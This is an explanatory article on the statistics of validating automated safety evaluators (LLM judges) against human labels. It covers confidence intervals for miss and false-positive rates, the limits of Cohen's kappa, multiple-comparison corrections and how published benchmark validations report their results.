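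A team can also choose its sample size based on how serious it would be to overlook a weakness. The usual choice of 5% significance and 80% power allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of overlooking the weakness. If overlooking it would be worse than a false alarm, the team can accept a 20% chance of a false alarm and raise power to 95%, which cuts the chance of overlooking the weakness to 5%. Telling a miss rate of 10% from one of 20% then takes about 216 harmful responses in each category, about 9% more than the 199 needed under the usual choice.

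## How should disagreement counts and category breakdowns be reported?

If a team writes that its evaluator missed 25% of harmful responses, readers can't tell whether it missed one of four or 50 of 200. The Wilson interval is 5% to 70% in the first case and 20% to 31% in the second. To check such a claim, a reader needs:

- the full two-by-two table of evaluator verdicts and human labels;
- the misses and false positives in each category, each with its own denominator;
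- the interval method and the confidence level;
- the sampling plan, including the number of different prompts, the flag rate and any weights;
- who labelled the responses, with what instructions, and whether they could see the evaluator's verdicts;
- who settled disputed labels, which responses they reread, and the error rates before and after;
- which categories the team fixed before labelling, and how many comparisons it made in total.

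Teams most easily forget to report how many breakdowns they tried. If a team divides its responses in 20 ways and reports only the most striking result, readers can't correct for the other 19.

A file with one row per response would cover much of the list. It needs only a prompt number, the category, the evaluator's verdict and every human label, so the team can publish it without the dangerous text. Other researchers with access to the responses could also run their own evaluator on them and compare the two evaluators with a paired test.

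### A model table

The invented team's results might look like this if it had divided its 200 responses equally among five categories:

| Category | Misses | 95% interval | False positives | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biological | 1 of 4 | 5% to 70% | 0 of 36 | 0% to 9.6% |
| Chemical | 3 of 4 | 30% to 95% | 0 of 36 | 0% to 9.6% |
| Cyber | 0 of 4 | 0% to 49% | 1 of 36 | 0.5% to 14.2% |
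| Explosives | 1 of 4 | 5% to 70% | 0 of 36 | 0% to 9.6% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0 of 4 | 0% to 49% | 0 of 36 | 0% to 9.6% |
| **All** | 5 of 20 (25%) | 11.2% to 46.9% | 1 of 180 (0.6%) | 0.1% to 3.1% |

A note under the table would supply the rest. For example:

"The team drew 40 responses at random from each of five equally large categories, which it had fixed before labelling, so the rates need no weights. No two responses answer the same prompt. The sample came from 10,000 responses, of which the evaluator flagged 8%. Two raters labelled every sampled response without seeing the evaluator's verdict. Where they differed, a third rater decided the label before the team compared the labels with the evaluator's verdicts. Nobody changed a label afterwards. Each interval is a separate 95% Wilson interval."

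Each row has enough information to rebuild that category's two-by-two table. In chemistry, the evaluator caught one harmful response, missed three and passed all 36 harmless ones. The category rows give no percentages, because a 75% miss rate for chemistry would look as reliable as the overall 25%, although it comes from only four harmful responses.

If reviewers reread the disagreements and changed some labels, the team should print the table twice, once with the original labels and once with the new ones. Such a review can only lower the error rates, so readers need to see how much of the result depends on it.

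### What Cohen's kappa adds, and what it hides

Many validations report a single measure of agreement, often Cohen's kappa. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own overall share of "harmful" verdicts:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the invented example, the evaluator labels 8% of responses harmful and the humans label 10% harmful. By chance, both would label 0.8% of responses harmful (0.08 × 0.10) and 82.8% not harmful (0.92 × 0.90), so p_e is 83.6%. The observed agreement is 97%, so kappa is 0.134/0.164, or 0.82.

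Three more misses would lower agreement only slightly, to 95.5%, but kappa would fall to 0.70 and the miss rate would rise from 25% to 40%. Kappa is more informative than raw agreement when harm is rare, because an evaluator that never flags anything would have 90% agreement but a kappa of zero. Kappa is still uncertain when there are few disagreements. With six, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for kappa of about 0.67 to 0.96, and the formula itself is doubtful with so few errors.

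Kappa also changes with the share of harmful responses, even if the evaluator stays the same. The next table keeps the miss rate at 25% and the false-positive rate at 0.56%:

| Responses that are harmful | Agreement | Kappa |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 99.4% | 0.20 |
| 1% | 99.2% | 0.65 |
| 10% | 97.0% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 87.2% | 0.74 |
| 90% | 77.4% | 0.37 |

When only one response in 1,000 is harmful, the evaluator wrongly flags about seven harmless responses for every harmful one it catches, which lowers kappa. When most responses are harmful, missed harmful responses lower kappa instead. Equally good evaluators can therefore get very different kappas if they are validated on different mixes of responses.

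Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They tested whether judges gave the same verdict on a response after translation, and measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows more than two raters. When judging whether responses were refusals, the model Command A gave matching verdicts 99.89% of the time on one group of questions, yet its alpha was 0.00. The group had 300 responses, each in six languages, and a single differing verdict among those 1,800 would produce exactly these figures. The zero alpha therefore probably reflects one verdict rather than total unreliability. For this reason, Vishnubhotla and colleagues also report raw agreement.

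Even with a fixed mix of responses, kappa can't replace the two error rates, because it stays the same if the evaluator and the humans swap verdicts. If they swapped verdicts on all 200 responses, the humans would call 16 responses harmful, and the evaluator would miss one of those and wrongly flag five of the other 184. The miss rate would fall from 25% to 6%, but kappa would still be 0.82. The swap also doesn't change the *F1 score*, another common summary. It is 2 × caught / (2 × caught + misses + false positives), which is 0.83 in both cases.

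Kappa treats both raters the same way, so it suits comparisons between two human raters, where neither is the reference for the other. When comparing an evaluator with humans, a team can report kappa alongside the two error rates and the share of responses that humans called harmful.

### Intervals that hold for all categories at once

Each interval in the model table has about 95% coverage, but readers usually look at all of them together. If the ten category intervals are independent, all ten will contain their true rates only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power).

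*Joint* or *simultaneous* intervals are wide enough that all of them contain their true rates in at least 95% of repeated samples, so they remain valid whichever category the reader picks out. The simplest way to get them is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by the number of intervals. With five intervals, each needs 99% confidence, so 2.58 replaces 1.96 in the formula. With ten, each needs 99.5%, and the factor is 2.81.

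For the three misses among four harmful chemical responses, the five-category correction widens the Wilson interval from 30%–95% to 22%–97%. Wilson's approximation is rough with only four responses, so a team that needs guaranteed coverage can use the 99% Clopper-Pearson interval, which runs from 11% to 99.9%. The widening is modest with larger samples, such as FAR.AI's 20 misses among 60 harmful biological responses, where the interval goes from 22.7%–45.9% to 20.0%–50.0%.

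The ordinary interval is enough for a category the team chose before labelling. If the team wants to claim that the false-positive rate is below some limit in every category, it should use the joint intervals. In the model table, using them raises the highest upper limit from 14% to 20%.

### When to merge or withhold small cells

Official statisticians have long had to decide which percentages are too uncertain to publish. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, set out the rules of the US agency that compiles national health statistics. Many of its reports have no room for intervals, so the agency needs an automatic way to decide which percentages to print. The main steps are:

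1. Withhold the percentage if the denominator, or the effective sample size, is below 30.
2. Otherwise, calculate the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, adapted where necessary for complex surveys. Withhold the percentage if the interval is at least 30 percentage points wide.
3. Publish the percentage if the interval is no more than 5 points wide.
4. For widths in between, divide the width by the percentage itself. Withhold the percentage if this relative width exceeds 130%.

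If the count is zero and the interval is narrow enough, a reviewer decides whether to publish. Survey estimates with fewer than eight degrees of freedom also go to a reviewer if they pass the other tests. *kg_nchs* (Ward, 2019) describes a command for the statistics program Stata that applies the standards.

In the model table, the three misses among four harmful chemical responses fail the first step. FAR.AI's five false positives among 66 harmless chemical responses pass it, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of 2.5% to 16.8%. The interval's width of 14.3 points is acceptable on its own, but it is 189% of the observed rate of 7.6%, so the agency would withhold that percentage too. The standards set no minimum number of events, but when errors are rare and the interval is wider than 5 points, the 130% limit in effect requires about 11 events.

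These rules can hide the more important error rate when applied to a harm evaluator. The invented team would have to withhold the evaluator's overall miss rate of 25%, because the denominator is only 20. It could publish the false-positive rate of 0.6%, because the interval for one error in 180 is only about 3 percentage points wide. Readers would then see that the evaluator rarely raises a false alarm but not that it missed a quarter of the harmful responses.

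The fourth step also depends on whether the team reports the percentage the evaluator got wrong or the percentage it got right. FAR.AI could not publish that the evaluator wrongly flagged 7.6% of harmless chemical responses, but it could publish that the evaluator correctly passed 92.4% of them, because the same 14.3 points are only 15% of 92.4. In such cases, though, the agency requires a footnote warning that the opposite percentage may be unreliable.

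Parker and colleagues allow an exception for reports whose figures staff assess one by one. In these, the agency may print an unreliable percentage if the analysts can justify it and a footnote identifies the problem. They also note that a count of zero, or of only a few events, can be useful. Safety work often needs this exception, because a dash in the table would hide a category in which the evaluator missed four of five harmful responses.

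The case for withholding is that people copy percentages into summaries and charts without their intervals. A team can prevent this by withholding only the percentage and always reporting the count with its interval. Readers can see from "3 of 4" that the sample is small, and the interval shows how little the team knows about the rate. The threshold of 30 works well for deciding which percentages to print, as long as the team applies it to the effective sample size.

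Another option is to merge categories, and Parker and colleagues suggest considering broader groups even when the narrow ones meet the standards. However, a merger can make a real weakness in one category look smaller. In the model table, combining chemistry with explosives would give four misses among eight harmful responses, and combining it with cyber would give three among eight. A team that chooses between these mergers after seeing the errors can make chemistry look better or worse. It should therefore decide on mergers before it looks at the misses, using the denominators or a shared feature such as the same section of the evaluator's instructions. It should still publish the original counts, perhaps in an appendix.

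### What published validations report

Few validations report everything readers need, but Timm and colleagues come close. They publish counts, denominators and Wilson intervals by domain and by model, before and after the review of disagreements, along with the labelling instructions. The main omissions are the flag rate and the weights that readers would need to apply the error rates outside the sample.

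*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government bodies from eight countries and the European Union. They gave two models prompts in ten languages and had another model judge the responses. The report gives the number of prompts in each of five harm categories, from 100 on violent crimes to 251 on jailbreaking, and defines the categories and what counts as an acceptable response. But its main measure of the judge is a *discrepancy rate*, the percentage of verdicts that differ from the human ones. This rate combines misses and false positives, so it could be the same for a language in which the judge mostly misses harmful responses and one in which it mostly flags acceptable ones.

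Vij and colleagues report that most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking, and that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. The institutes also added a "not applicable" label during the work to deal with awkward cases. This affects the denominators, so a validation report should state how many responses received the label and how they were counted. Annotators recorded their reasons whenever they disagreed with the judge, so it is especially important to state whether they labelled each response before seeing the judge's verdict.

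The consortium MLCommons measures the two kinds of error separately. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on its general safety benchmark, explains that three raters labelled each response used to train the evaluator and that the majority determined the label. It also explains how the evaluator's errors produce an error band around a model's score, and that this band can span several grades. But the text of its sections on the evaluator and grading doesn't give either error rate as a number. MLCommons keeps the evaluator's exact design secret so that developers can't use it to get a perfect score, but it could publish the error counts without revealing the design.

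MLCommons reports a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7% for a later evaluator, used in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. Its short answer on how the evaluator works doesn't give the counts behind these rates. The Wilson interval for the false safe rate would be 8% to 33% if the evaluator missed 6 of 35 harmful responses, but 14% to 21% if it missed 60 of 350.

The sampling plan matters just as much for the second figure. If the evaluator wrongly flagged 29.7% of all harmless responses, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to break the rules on about 30% of prompts. The top grade in *AILuminate* allows at most 0.1%, so the labelled responses were probably harder to judge than typical ones. Readers need the sampling plan to know how much harder.

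Other research groups summarise agreement in one number. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark of safety in South Asian languages, describes its labelling well. Eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 responses, balanced across harm categories, languages and models, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. The paper reports an average kappa of 0.64 across harm categories between the judge, GPT-4o, and the humans. An average kappa doesn't show in which categories agreement is weak, or whether the judge is too strict or too lenient in them.

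*IndicSafeEval* (2026) studies persuasive jailbreaks in Indian languages. Two people labeled each example, and the paper reports a separate kappa for each language. For yes-or-no verdicts, kappa is 0.8381 in Hindi, 0.8435 in Bengali and 0.8056 in Marathi. Four decimal places suggest far more precision than most validations can achieve. Even with equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses, which is close to the best case for precision, the gap between Bengali and Marathi would exceed the usual margin of error only with about 1,700 or more responses per language.

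Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, list the size of each of their eight datasets and state that one person labelled all 534 entries. They balanced the labels in each set and score the judges by F1. The jailbreak set has only 34 entries, so about 17 are successful attacks, and one more miss would raise a judge's miss rate by about 6 percentage points. A reader could not tell from the F1 score alone whether a miss or a false positive had changed it.

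### Matching the wording to the evidence

A precise table doesn't help much if the sentence people quote from the report overstates the table's results. "Observed in" requires the least evidence, "consistent with" requires more, and "higher than" requires the most.

The phrase "observed in" limits a claim to the sample. If the labels are right, the invented team can accurately write that it observed misses in three of the four harmful chemical responses. It should not shorten this to "the evaluator misses most chemical harm", because the present tense turns a count from the sample into a claim about all harmful chemical responses.

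A result is "consistent with" a true rate if that rate could plausibly have produced the counts. Three misses in four are consistent with any miss rate from 30% to 95%. The phrase is misleading when a team mentions only the possibility it favours. The chemical misses are consistent with a special weakness in chemistry, but also with a single miss rate of about 35% in all five categories. In cyber, where the evaluator missed none of the four harmful responses, the team should report that it observed no misses and that this is consistent with a miss rate of up to 49%, rather than claim that the evaluator has no problem with cyber.

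The team can write "higher than" only for a comparison that it planned or corrected for the number of categories. The chemical miss rate does not qualify, since its corrected p-value is 0.16. Suppose the team then labels 94 fresh harmful chemical responses, as planned, and the evaluator misses 16. The Wilson interval is 10.8% to 25.9%, so the team can write that the chemical miss rate is higher than its limit of 10%. It can't write that the rate is higher than in cyber, because it labelled no fresh cyber responses.

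Words such as "reliably" need a stated standard. *IndicSafeEval* concludes from its kappas that the judge "reliably reproduces human decisions" on what is safe. The invented evaluator has a similar kappa but misses a quarter of harmful responses, so kappa alone can't support that wording.

Explanations for disagreements also need evidence. *IndicSafe* recalculated its kappa with smaller penalties for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", and the value rose from 0.64 to 0.67. The paper takes this as a sign that many differences come from borderline cases rather than systematic unreliability. But a judge that made the systematic error of always labelling ambiguous responses unsafe would also produce near misses. Counting the differences in each direction would help to separate the two explanations. Similarly, a team that has read only the responses its evaluator missed can report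 that three of the five opened with a disclaimer, but not that the disclaimers caused the misses.
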